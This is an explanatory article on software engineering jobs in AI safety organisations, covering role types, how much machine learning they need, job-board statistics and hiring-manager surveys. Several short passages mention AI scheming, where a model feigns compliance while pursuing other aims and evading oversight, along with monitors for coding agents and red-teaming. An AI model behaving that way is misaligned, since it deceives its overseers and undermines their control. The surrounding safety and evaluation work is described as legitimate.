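# What software engineers do in AI safety organisations, and how much machine learning theory they need first

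## The organisations, the job titles and the meanings of "ML theory"

AI safety is the study and reduction of harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether the harm comes from misuse or from behaviour the systems' makers did not intend. Most of the work is experimental. People test AI models, look inside them, retrain them to see what changes and build filters that block dangerous use. All of this needs software, so AI safety organisations employ software engineers alongside researchers, often in the same small team. Some of these engineers have spent years in machine learning (ML), in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Others come from elsewhere in the software industry and, before they apply, can hardly tell what the jobs involve or how much ML they need to learn first.

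In January 2023 a full-stack engineer in Japan (one who builds both the visible part of a web application and the servers behind it) asked what software engineers in AI safety actually do. The question was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, and is listed under 13 January on EA Forum's *Software engineering* topic page. About fifteen hours of reading had left the engineer with more questions than before. Most organisations had openings for ML engineers, for DevOps engineers, who automate the release and running of software, or for general developers, but the engineer could find only three pieces about engineers in the field, all on one careers site. The job descriptions listed much the same skills even where the organisations had very different plans for making AI safe. The engineer also asked whether anybody wanted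 frontend skills, who cleaned up the data, and how much ML theory a newcomer should learn beforehand, since the signals so far had been "very mixed".

### Who employs the engineers

The term "AI safety organisation" covers any organisation, or team within one, whose main work is to study or reduce harm from AI systems. It includes four rather different kinds of employer.

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each has safety teams inside a much larger business. DeepMind's is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, recommend doing safety research there because it gives researchers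 access to frontier models, information about how the company produced them and a great deal of computing power. Engineers who join also have to work with the company's internal systems. When Google DeepMind advertised places on the team in February 2025, team leader Rohin Shah said that Google makes everything medium hard, in that small experiments go more slowly than they would on a university machine but very large ones are possible. The team has a small engineering group to help its researchers work with these systems.

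People dispute whether work at these companies should count as safety work. Some suspect the companies of "safety washing", which means showing concern about safety to hold off regulation and attract talent. Shah replies that DeepMind's founders cared about AGI safety in 2010, when being associated with it could only hurt them. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, says the answer depends on the role and the company.

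Governments have set up their own institutes. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Much of its work consists of evaluations, which are repeatable tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In January 2024, its openings included a research scientist, a software engineer, a frontend developer, a head of engineering and a chief information security officer. This answers part of the forum post, since at least one safety organisation wanted frontend skills.

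*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is a good starting point for nonprofits and universities. Its examples include the University of California, Berkeley, and METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and works on safety standards that AI companies might adopt. In universities, professors often lead the research and also teach. Much of the relevant academic work isn't labelled "safety", which makes it harder for outsiders to find. 80,000 Hours guesses that universities pay less than companies and nonprofits. At the top of the range, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) came with a salary of $350,000 to $500,000.

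### How a language model learns and runs

Most of the work concerns large language models, which are neural networks: long chains of simple arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. Training begins with random weights. The training program feeds in a batch of text and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave little probability to the tokens that actually followed. It then calculates which direction to shift each weight to lower the loss, and shifts them all slightly. Repeating this over an enormous body of text takes thousands of processors weeks or months, and produces a model that continues text plausibly. Further training on examples of good answers, called fine-tuning,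 makes the model more like an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Reinforcement learning is a large enough undertaking that Anthropic has several teams for it, according to its job listing *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)*.

After training, the weights usually stay fixed and the organisation runs the model for users. Engineers call this inference, or serving. The model receives the user's text as tokens, computes internal numbers called activations layer by layer, and produces probabilities for the next token from the last layer. The serving software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. If another program lets the model run commands or search files between answers, the combination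 is an agent. Engineers need a sandbox to test an agent, which is an isolated computing environment where the agent's code cannot affect anything outside. Each test produces a transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls and results. Many engineering jobs in AI safety consist of building, speeding up or inspecting some part of this process.

### Role families, and titles that do not match them

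Infrastructure engineers build and run the computing systems and tools that researchers use, and theirs is the job family closest to ordinary software work. In January 2024, UK AISI wanted a software engineer to build interfaces for experts and for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), fast and secure connections to models, and systems for hosting and fine-tuning its own models. UK AISI's *Software Engineer* post, on its Core Technology team, was open to applicants from junior level upwards.

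Data engineers collect, clean, convert and store training data and test outputs, such as text, human ratings and transcripts. ML engineers get models to train and run quickly and at scale. Some jobs combine both kinds of work, such as Anthropic's *Machine Learning Systems Engineer, Research Tools*, where the engineer develops the software that turns data into tokens for fine-tuning.

A research engineer builds and runs experiments on models and helps interpret the results. For one safety research role, Anthropic wanted someone to contribute ideas, figures and text to papers, and to run experiments that would inform its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on what precautions more capable models require. A research scientist chooses the questions and designs the experiments, and usually writes code too. According to 80,000 Hours, people who lead research need less programming and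 more research taste, skill at judging which questions and experiments are worth the effort.

Security engineers protect the models, the data and the people who work with them. On UK AISI's security team, which was hiring in July 2026, they build platforms with safe default settings, so that researchers can work quickly without becoming security experts.

Job titles are a poor guide to which of these families a job belongs to. Anthropic has used the title "Machine Learning Systems Engineer, Research Tools" for the tokenization job. It used nearly the same title for an infrastructure engineering job, Anthropic's *Machine Learning Systems Engineer, Research Tools (Artifacts)*, which involves building libraries and infrastructure that help researchers keep track of their work. Research engineers on UK AISI's model transparency team automate experiments and solve infrastructure problems so that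 the whole team moves faster, according to UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Model Transparency*. Another organisation might well call the same person an infrastructure engineer.

Jobs with the same title can differ within a single company too. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) required at least three years in software development, ML engineering or ML research, and some experience of working with research teams. The company's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) required at least five years of software development, including three spent testing, maintaining or launching products. The second reads much more like a job for an experienced product engineer.

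Applicants learn more from the duties in a job description than from its title, because some employers have more or less stopped distinguishing between engineers and scientists. Anthropic told applicants for its *Research Engineer, RSP Evaluations (Autonomy)* role that it had no boundaries between engineering and research and expected all technical staff to do both as needed. UK AISI's transparency team treats the two as ends of a spectrum and asks applicants to mark which end they lean towards. DeepMind's safety team recruited for separate scientist and engineer roles in 2025. By July 2026, Farquhar and Shah thought of everybody as a "member of technical staff" who leaned towards one or the other, although Google was still advertising for a "Research Engineer" that month.

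### Four levels of knowledge

How much ML theory engineers need is hard to answer partly because people use "ML theory" to mean nearly everything from knowing what a neural network is to proving theorems about one. At least four meanings need to be separated, and each can be identified by a characteristic task.

1. **Knowing how models behave, as a user of them.** This means having a feel for what a model does with different instructions, knowing that the same question can produce different answers and that a fluent answer can be false, and being able to call a model from a program. A marking task is to build the web page through which a biologist tries to coax dangerous instructions out of a model. A good web developer can do that without ever having trained anything.

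2. **Working ML knowledge.** This is the ability to train, run, change and debug neural networks, and to read a paper well enough to reproduce it. The marking task comes from DeepMind's safety team, which, as 80,000 Hours relates, offered a rough test for research engineers: anybody who could reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours was probably worth an interview. It is a fair test of the level, because papers leave things out. The engineer has to fill the gaps, notice when the loss has stopped falling for the wrong reason, and find out whether a different result comes from a bug or from the paper.

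3. **Knowledge of large-scale training and serving systems.** A model too big for one processor has to run on many at once, and then networks, memory and broken hardware matter as much as the model. In Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*, the company gives typical tasks: making the cluster, the linked machines that do the training, more reliable for big jobs, and getting more work through it. Somebody who has run large distributed systems at a bank or a search company starts well ahead here, even with little ML.

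4. **ML theory.** In the strict sense this is the mathematics that proves why and when learning algorithms work. A marking task is to prove a limit on how many more mistakes a trained model can make on unseen data than it made on its training data.

The levels do not have to be learned in order. A theorist may never have logged in to a cluster, and an engineer can keep one running without ever having proved a theorem. Working ML knowledge also includes some mathematics, namely the calculus, linear algebra and probability that explain how training adjusts the weights. Learning these subjects shows an engineer how the tool works, but proving what it will do on new data belongs to ML theory.

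In a reply to the forum post, an engineer who had recently joined DeepMind's alignment team wrote that the work regularly needed a fair amount of ML knowledge but almost never ML theory. Distinguishing the meanings of "ML theory" resolves the apparent contradiction.

Theoretical AI safety research is different from ML theory, though the names are easy to confuse. It uses similar skills to study different questions. People in the field reason about how future systems might behave, and many spend much of their time proving theorems or devising mathematical frameworks. 80,000 Hours names the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, as one of the few organisations that hired contributors for theoretical work as of 2023. The Center looked for, among other things, experience in designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising loose concepts. Such jobs are a small part of AI safety, and not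 every safety job needs the same preparation.

### What counts as evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on what engineers do and need to know, and all have limitations. Job advertisements are plentiful and name concrete tasks, but they are meant to attract applicants and describe the candidate an employer hopes for. Readers may also take them too literally. Google DeepMind's safety team found that people often overestimated what it was looking for. Hiring managers know whom they turn down and why, though each mainly knows one team. Public code shows in detail what engineers built, but it leaves out whatever the organisation kept private and seldom shows how much ML the person who wrote it knew.

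Published engineering reports explain what the code was for and what problems engineers had with it, but companies limit what the reports can include. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI companies began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022, and a former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewing papers and blog posts. Engineers' accounts of their own days are the most direct answer to the forum post, but few engineers have written one, and those who dislike the work or leave early are probably less likely to. Courses and entry tests show what teachers and recruiters think is worth testing, which may be more than engineers use on the job, or different from it.

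Nearly all of this material is dated. The two articles that the EA Forum recommends as further reading for software engineers are from November 2021 and February 2022, before AI systems could write, run and correct code over many steps. In 2026, Farquhar and Shah allow such coding agents in every engineering interview and expect most candidates who refuse to use them to fail. Workplace data and experiments on AI-written code can show how much the work has changed since the older advice was written, but most of them cover software engineers in general, so applying the results to a safety team takes some guesswork.

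## What job advertisements list as tasks and requirements

Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours listed 3,654 jobs in AI safety and AI security from 540 organisations on its public job board. It gives each posting one or more tags for the main skills involved, and 758 postings (20.7%) have the tag "software engineering". Only research (43%) and policy (24.4%) are more common.

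The share of postings with the software tag depends heavily on the employer. It is 39.2% of 645 postings at six large AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek) and 33% at UK AISI, or 71 of 215. At other public bodies, such as the European Commission, it is only 11.7%, or 20 postings in three years. On this evidence, UK AISI is the main option for engineers who want to do this work for a government.

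Nearly half of the software postings (362 of 758) also have the research tag, and 231 have the tag for information security, the protection of computers and data from theft and tampering. Information security is the most common tag at the AI companies, where it appears on 48.7% of all postings and about half of the software postings. Only 83 postings in the whole collection (2.3%) have the data tag. The forum post asked who cleans up the data, and this low number suggests that it is mostly engineers and researchers with other job titles.

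These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. 80,000 Hours regularly checks the vacancy pages of organisations it knows, takes outside suggestions, and normally spends less than a minute on each role from a familiar employer. It aims to list only jobs that help with the problems it considers most pressing, or that prepare people to help later, so the large share of security work at the companies partly reflects which of their jobs it selects. Its staff write in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) that some of their decisions about which jobs to include and how to categorise them are surely wrong.

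A worse limitation for anyone asking about ML is that the board has no tags for ML or frontend work, so someone who builds web pages for reading transcripts and someone who speeds up training on thousands of processors both count as software engineers. "Research" is just as broad. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, warns that writers on the subject often leave the word undefined, and that it sometimes includes legal and policy research.

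A tag on a job listing doesn't amount to a requirement. Apollo Research is a London organisation that tests AI models for scheming, in which a model appears to do what its developers intend but has other aims and can evade oversight. A careers site for the effective altruism community files the company's *Backend Software Engineer (Research team)* (2025) under software engineering, research and information security. In the full advertisement, Apollo treats security experience as a bonus and doesn't ask for research experience. The research tag is presumably there because the engineer would build tools for researchers. If 80,000 Hours tags jobs in the same way, many of its 362 "research" postings are open to engineers who have never done research.

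### Tool-building jobs with no ML requirement

Requirements show only in the full advertisements, and several employers in AI safety advertise software jobs for which they require no ML.

Apollo Research's spring 2025 advertisement for an *Evals Software Engineer* had one absolute requirement, experience writing production-quality Python. Other people rely on production code every day, so it has to handle errors, keep working through updates, and make sense to colleagues who did not write it. Apollo wanted strong generalists and would accept evidence such as five years of professional work, a popular open-source tool, or having built a company's software from the start. Experience with language-model agents and an interest in AI safety were only bonuses.

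By December 2025 Apollo Research had gone from two full-time software engineers on its evaluations team to a software team of four, and it was hiring a backend engineer and a full-stack engineer. The backend engineer would build tools that run thousands of agent tests in parallel on remote machines, a store for the transcripts, and a service that monitors the company's own coding agents and flags undesired behaviour as it happens. *Full-stack Software Engineer* (2025) lists the main task as building an "IDE for evaluations", similar to the programs in which developers write and debug code. Researchers would use it to search transcripts for interesting fragments, compare two test runs and edit the logs together. The full-stack job required React, a standard tool for building web interfaces, as well as Python.

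UK AISI's Core Technology team does similar work for a whole institute. In June 2026 it was advertising for software engineers. A new engineer might add a feature to the sandboxes for Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation software, or get a new kind of open-weights model (one whose weights anybody can download) running on the institute's servers. During a test of a frontier model, the engineer might have to work out why Inspect has broken after the model's developer changed its programming interface. Three of UK AISI's eight selection criteria concern code (production quality, efficiency and Python), four concern dealing with people, including written communication and teamwork, and the last is tackling challenging problems. ML operations, which means running and fine-tuning models as a service, is listed only as "desired".

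Anthropic's job description for a *Senior+ Software Engineer, Research Tools* includes the line "No ML or Research experience is required". The engineer joins a research team, finds out what slows it down and builds tools to fix that, such as a page where people rate a model's answers, a system for launching and monitoring experiments, or a chart that helps researchers see how a model fails. Anthropic looks for at least five years of software engineering experience, mainly full-stack, and offers $300,000 to $405,000. It offers $320,000 to $405,000 for its tokenisation job, for which it wants "demonstrated machine learning expertise".

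On a comparable team at OpenAI, the *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* builds internal tools that staff use to label and inspect data, review cases where a model failed, and feed what they learn back into training. The company puts particular weight on mental health and the protection of vulnerable users. It asks for an interest in ML but says direct experience is not necessary.

Other engineers maintain the computers that researchers use. The Center for AI Safety's *DevOps Engineer* (2025) keeps a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most neural networks train, available to the organisation's own researchers and to academics at universities such as Stanford and Cambridge. The engineer also produces billing reports, helps users who get stuck and maintains small public websites for research projects. The organisation wanted a full-stack generalist who had run systems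 that customers use around the clock, and it listed experience with ML pipelines as only "beneficial".

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, advertises a more specialised job of this kind, *Infrastructure Engineer*. It requires three years of experience administering clusters and deep knowledge of the software that distributes work among the machines, either Kubernetes or an older system such as Slurm. The engineer has to be on call during waking hours before big deadlines, for a few weeks each quarter. Experience supporting ML work on GPUs is preferred but not required.

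Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* is harder to classify, because interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model, but the requirements are mainly about software engineering. Anthropic asks for 5 to 10 or more years of experience building software, high proficiency in at least one programming language and extreme curiosity about unfamiliar fields, and says applicants need no research experience. It lists knowledge of transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and PyTorch, a standard library for building and training networks, only under what strong candidates "may also have".

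This engineer builds systems that read and alter a model's activations while it runs, moves petabytes of those activations, and looks for bottlenecks in training jobs that span many chips. Anyone doing this work would soon have to learn how transformers work. Anthropic is willing to let a good engineer learn this on the job, probably because, according to the same advertisement, engineering and infrastructure have become a bottleneck for the research.

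### Security

Nearly half of the AI companies' postings carry the security tag, and at least one security job, at UK AISI, is open to people from outside the security profession. For its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* post, the institute wanted a strong software engineer with an interest in security and said explicitly that the person need not be a career specialist. It expected the engineer to develop deeper security knowledge on the job, with mentoring and a learning budget. The tasks include working out with researchers how somebody might attack a new evaluation system, signing software so that tampering can be detected, and preparing and rehearsing responses to incidents. Experience with ML operations and a practical understanding of AI risks are listed as "desired". This is a single government post, so it is weak evidence of what the companies expect of their own security staff.

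Security also comes up in advertisements for jobs with other titles. Apollo counts it as a bonus for backend engineers, and UK AISI's Core Technology team lists it as desired. FAR.AI makes an interest in improving security essential for its infrastructure engineer. It works with governments and AI developers that have strict requirements, and it holds sensitive material such as unpublished ways of attacking models. Apollo has since started selling security too. Its *Full-stack Software Engineer (Product)*, from August 2026, works on Watcher, a product that monitors other companies' coding agents.

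### Where employers do ask for ML

ML requirements appear as the work moves from building tools towards running experiments. The mildest is familiarity with ML tools, as in UK AISI's *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* role. The engineer joins a team that assesses what AI models can do in science, including how people might misuse them in chemistry and biology. Most of the requirements are usual for a senior engineer: production Python, cloud systems, and ownership of large projects. The institute also asks for familiarity with PyTorch and the tools around language models, but not for any knowledge of biology. Only UK nationals can apply, and the successful candidate must pass security vetting.

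UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* post, on the Model Transparency team, is a step up in requirements, which it lists separately for the two roles. Scientists need hands-on research experience with language models, research taste and the ability to find flaws in other people's safety claims. Engineers need production Python, familiarity with PyTorch and a record of building systems for ML research. They also need to have worked with language models at scale "in some capacity", such as by fine-tuning, deploying, evaluating or building software around them. An engineer who has run a large product on top of a language model could meet that last requirement without having trained one. Both roles require the ability to supervise AI agents and check their work.

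FAR.AI's *Research Engineer* implements ML algorithms, runs experiments and is credited as an author on papers, but needs significant experience in either software engineering or ML, not necessarily both. FAR.AI prefers candidates who know PyTorch and basic mathematics, and encourages applications from strong engineers "who are new to ML". Its *Senior Research Engineer* needs Python, significant software experience, a history of mentoring, and a speciality in ML, high-performance computing or technical leadership. The ML speciality requires substantial experience of training transformers and a good knowledge of basic linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics. The other two do not require ML expertise, though the computing speciality includes distributed systems of the kind that train large models.

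Anthropic looks for research engineers for its London Alignment Science team who have some experience contributing to empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical AI safety work. It says strong candidates "may" also have written papers.

The Center for AI Safety has the strictest requirements. In its *Research Engineer* advertisement from early 2026, it described the candidate as a PhD student or researcher in ML with at least one paper at a top conference, or someone who had made meaningful research contributions at a leading AI lab. By the middle of the year, its *Research Engineer/Scientist* advertisement listed several papers instead of one. The newer advertisement also covers scientists, so the organisation may not have raised its requirements for engineers. In another post, it says its senior research engineers should have a master's degree or doctorate and four years of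 research experience.

None of these employers asks for ML theory in the strict sense. The Center for AI Safety has the most academic requirements, but it warns in both of its research engineer advertisements that people with mainly theoretical backgrounds are generally not a strong fit. The mathematics that FAR.AI lists is part of working ML knowledge.

### The roles side by side

Employers differ in how firmly they word their lists. FAR.AI separates "essential" from "preferable", UK AISI "required" from "desired", and Apollo "must" from "bonus". Anthropic, OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety mostly write that a candidate "may" or "might" be a good fit, so the ML entries for their jobs are less firm than they look.

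| Role | Main tasks | Required skills | ML required | ML merely welcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Research Tools | Interfaces for human feedback, experiment launchers, visualisations | 5+ years, full-stack; React, TypeScript, Python | None | Background in ML or work with ML researchers |
| OpenAI, Safety Engineering | Tools for labelling data and reviewing model failures | 5+ years; JavaScript, React, a backend language, databases | An interest | Direct experience |
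| Apollo Research, backend | Parallel test runs, transcript storage, monitoring of coding agents | Production Python | None | Language-model agents or evaluations |
| Apollo Research, full-stack | Search, comparison and editing of test results | Production Python and React | None | Language-model agents or evaluations |
| UK AISI, Core Technology | Evaluation software, sandboxes, model hosting | Production Python, communication, teamwork | None | ML operations, fine-tuning |
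| UK AISI, Security | Secure cloud systems, attack analysis, incident response | Production code, cloud systems, an instinct for security | None | ML operations, AI risks |
| Center for AI Safety, DevOps | GPU cluster, user support, small websites | Full-stack development, running live systems | None | ML pipelines |
| FAR.AI, infrastructure | GPU cluster, access control, support for researchers | 3+ years of cluster administration; Kubernetes or similar | None | ML work on GPU clusters |
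| Anthropic, Interpretability | Systems for extracting and changing activations | 5–10+ years; one language in depth, Python | None on arrival | Transformers, PyTorch, GPU performance |
| FAR.AI, research engineer | ML algorithms, experiments, papers | Significant software or ML experience; one object-oriented language | None, if strong in software | PyTorch, basic mathematics |
| UK AISI, Chem-Bio | Shared platform, agent systems, evaluation tools | Senior-level production Python, cloud, Kubernetes | Familiarity with PyTorch and language-model tools | Nothing further |
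| UK AISI, Model Transparency (engineers) | Scaling and automating experiments | Production Python, systems for ML research | PyTorch familiarity; language models at scale | Very large models, interpretability tools |
| Anthropic, tokenisation | Turning data into tokens for training | Significant software experience, Python | "Demonstrated" expertise | Language models, tokenisation algorithms |
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | Experiments on safety techniques | Significant software, ML or research engineering | Some empirical AI research | Papers, reinforcement learning |
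| FAR.AI, senior research engineer (ML option) | Large-scale training to study deception | Significant software experience, Python, mentoring | Substantial experience of training transformers | Nothing further |
| Center for AI Safety, research engineer | Experiments, datasets, training, papers | Communication, ownership of projects | A top-conference paper or research at a leading lab; running and debugging experiments | Work on safety-relevant topics |

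The table shows that every kind of employer in it, from frontier labs to small nonprofits, has jobs without an ML requirement. These sixteen jobs are not a random sample, so the table can't show how common such jobs are. The title "research engineer" covers nearly the whole range of requirements, from no ML needed before joining Anthropic's interpretability team to published papers at the Center for AI Safety.

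### Web skills and years of experience

Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo also want engineers with frontend skills, as UK AISI does. Their reasons are similar. Researchers and policy staff have to read, rate and compare a lot of model output, and good software makes this faster. Apollo counts experience of designing rich interfaces, especially for expert users, as a bonus. Anthropic wants people who have built applications that users loved. All three employers also expect these engineers to write backend code, usually in Python, so a developer who has only done frontend work would need to learn backend development, but not ML.

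Employers that don't ask for ML tend to ask for years of software experience instead. Anthropic and OpenAI want at least five years, and FAR.AI wants three for its infrastructure post. Apollo sets no minimum but mentions five years as one way to impress it. The most accessible of these jobs was on UK AISI's Core Technology team, where even junior engineers could apply and most offers were between £65,000 and £145,000. By autumn 2026, however, four of the eight entries in the institute's *Current openings*, including the one for Core Technology, only invited people to register their interest in case a job came up. *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* is still open to software engineers at all levels, but the institute promises only to get in touch if something suitable appears.

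Figures for the wider job market fit this. 80,000 Hours found that most of the AI jobs on its board in 2023 and 2024 were for people with one to nine years of experience, and that few were entry-level. The figures cover policy and operations as well as software. Still, a lack of ML experience is clearly less of a handicap than a lack of work experience. Internships are not necessarily an easier way in for students either. The Center for AI Safety advertised a *Research Engineer Intern (Summer 2026)* position with a one-off stipend of $9,000 to $19,200, and was looking for people who had already co-authored a paper at a top conference.

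### From the advertisement to the person hired

Several employers say their lists describe an ideal. UK AISI tells Chem-Bio applicants that they don't need to meet all the criteria and that it can adapt the job and salary to them. Anthropic includes "100% of the skills needed to perform the job" in a list of things candidates don't need. Engineers who don't apply because they miss one requirement are probably making a mistake.

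Experience listed as optional can still affect who is hired, even when an employer truthfully says it requires no ML experience. UK AISI says it may take desired experience into account, so if twenty good Python programmers apply to Core Technology and three have also run language models in production, that extra experience could determine who gets the job.

Some jobs are never publicly advertised, and their requirements may be quite different from those in advertisements. 80,000 Hours often hears from employers that would love to hire people with many years or decades of experience, but it suspects that they may not advertise these positions publicly. If so, its job board understates the demand for senior people. Other organisations fill posts in closed rounds, through people they already know.

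Comparing each advertisement with the background of the person hired would settle the matter, but employers don't publish that information. The Center for AI Safety has marked its research engineer position as filled on its website, without stating whether the new engineer had the conference paper.

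## What hiring managers say in surveys and interviews

Hiring managers can explain why they turn down good programmers, and applicants can't learn this from job advertisements. Since 2024, several organisations have asked hiring managers about it. MATS Research, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors for about three months, has done so twice. 80,000 Hours has run a survey, and BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, has talked to managers at more than ten organisations.

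MATS and BlueDot have a stake in the answers, because both attract applicants more easily if employers say that well-prepared people are scarce. MATS says at the end of its second study that it accepts donations, and BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* ends with an invitation to take a BlueDot course. Some of their findings go against their interests, and those deserve more trust.

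### What organisations of different sizes wanted in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (an online pseudonym), Jones and colleagues interviewed senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists and policy experts for MATS. They held 31 interviews, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours, and promised the interviewees anonymity. They published what they took to be the shared view, mostly without counts, so readers usually can't tell how many people made a given point.

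"Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" sorts researchers into three types. Connectors open new research directions by linking theories about AI risk to experiments that somebody could run now. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Amplifiers can follow the research, but their main strength is managing people and projects, which helps everyone else produce more.

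Which type an organisation wanted depended on its size. Those with fewer than ten full-time staff mostly looked for Iterators, then ML engineers. A typical small organisation exists to pursue its founder's idea, so it already has a Connector, and the founding members can usually handle the management themselves. That changed as organisations approached twenty staff, and those with ten to thirty put Amplifiers first. Safety teams at frontier labs had a long backlog of experiments, so they most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong ML background. Hardly anyone wanted to hire Connectors, and one interviewee said there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

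These types describe researchers, and an infrastructure engineer doesn't really fit any of them, but two of the findings still matter to engineers. First, virtually every job at a frontier lab required very strong software skills, because many developers would "risk drowning" in codebases of that size. A good engineer from a large software company may already have those skills. Second, Iterators hired from outside AI safety could need six months or more of further learning about the field. Iterators run experiments, and nobody gave a similar estimate for people who build the tools.

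A member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented that the study understated the importance of research engineers. The person wrote that one of the team's recent papers would have been impossible if engineers had not solved some very hard problems. The team's most important vacancy at the time was for a manager. One of the interviewers replied that a research engineer is much like an Iterator anyway, and that each new manager makes room for five to ten more hires.

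Another commenter thought that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need was a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. All the later studies have the same weakness. Managers know who would help with their current plans, so their answers are useful to someone applying this year but are weaker evidence of what the field as a whole is missing.

### How much an applicant has to know about AI safety

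80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, from September 2025, summarises answers from 38 people who run leading organisations in the field. Several said that, outside technical research, a short course or a fellowship can give people enough AI context to get hired if they are talented or have spent one to three years building a relevant skill.

"Context" here means knowing what the risks are and who is working on them, which BlueDot teaches in a free 30-hour course. This context is much less than a working knowledge of ML, so the survey is not evidence that 30 hours of study will prepare anybody to train or debug a neural network.

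It is unclear whether the exception covers engineers, because 80,000 Hours reported the survey in a short newsletter and didn't say what counts as technical research. It surely covers research engineers, but probably not people who keep a cluster running for researchers, judging by some advertisements for such jobs that list ML experience only as a bonus.

The leaders recommended startups as a place to gain engineering experience and learn to move fast. They also urged applicants to publish their work, since employers need some evidence that a stranger can do the job. They found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Engineers are not on that list, but this is only weak evidence that they are easy to find, because the newsletter gives no figures and some of the 38 leaders may not have been hiring engineers.

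### Why a shortage of supervisors makes employers so selective

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He conducted and analysed all the interviews himself, and he describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It is still the most useful of these studies for applicants, because he explains how employers can turn away good candidates while being short of people.

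His explanation starts with the shortage of senior researchers, who can each supervise only a limited number of juniors well. A beginner needs somebody to help pick a manageable question, spot a flawed experiment and say when to give up on an idea. Extra funding doesn't solve the problem quickly, because an organisation that spends it on many juniors at once overwhelms the seniors it already has. Managers therefore choose people, most of them already experienced, who can direct their own work and contribute straight away. The promising beginners they turn away don't get the guidance that would make them supervisors in a few years, which presumably prolongs the shortage.

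Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them. He believed one person on Anthropic's Alignment Science team had 18. A manager with that many reports asks whether an applicant is worth the extra supervision and could soon supervise others. Kidd thinks this is why many people who have done a moderate amount of retraining still can't find jobs. MATS sponsors the podcast, though the host said the episode was not part of the sponsorship deal.

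Independence is hard to judge from a CV or an interview. According to Teichman, the strongest evidence is having worked directly with the candidate, and the next best is a recommendation from a trusted colleague. References from professors count for little because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant. Fellowships such as MATS have become a route into jobs partly because a mentor watches the fellow work for months and can then vouch for them.

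Some managers said that even three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. MATS has no obvious reason to invent this criticism of its own format. Other managers wanted trials of only four weeks, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but get less research from each.

The bottleneck isn't universal. Some larger organisations had enough senior staff to take on more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them.

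The number of people looking for these jobs keeps growing. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, many of them from programmes that accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Kidd estimated that the field was growing by about 25% a year and applications to MATS by 40% to 70%. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) reports that only 6% of 69 open roles at eight organisations in June suited beginners.

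People who don't sell training also describe a shortage. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said in the summer of 2026 that her organisation could raise the money it needed but was limited by the supply of people. It had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of a Business Insider article. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff the outside auditors that some American lawmakers want for AI companies. Neither account separates software engineers from researchers, so they don't show that METR or an auditor would hire anybody who can code.

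### Production work and coding agents

Teichman found that frontier labs treat safety research and its implementation as two different jobs. Researchers explore and test new ideas, and implementers build the successful ones into customer products. Implementers must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. MATS Research describes implementation as work for senior software engineers with years of industry experience.

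Labs fill most of these production roles internally because their existing engineers already know the company's systems and its standards for releasing code. Nobody can practise this work elsewhere, since it depends on models and systems that only the labs have, so a fellowship doesn't help much. External candidates have a better chance at research roles, especially if they know a subject such as evaluations. An outside engineer who wants to do production safety work may do better to join a lab in an ordinary engineering job and move across later.

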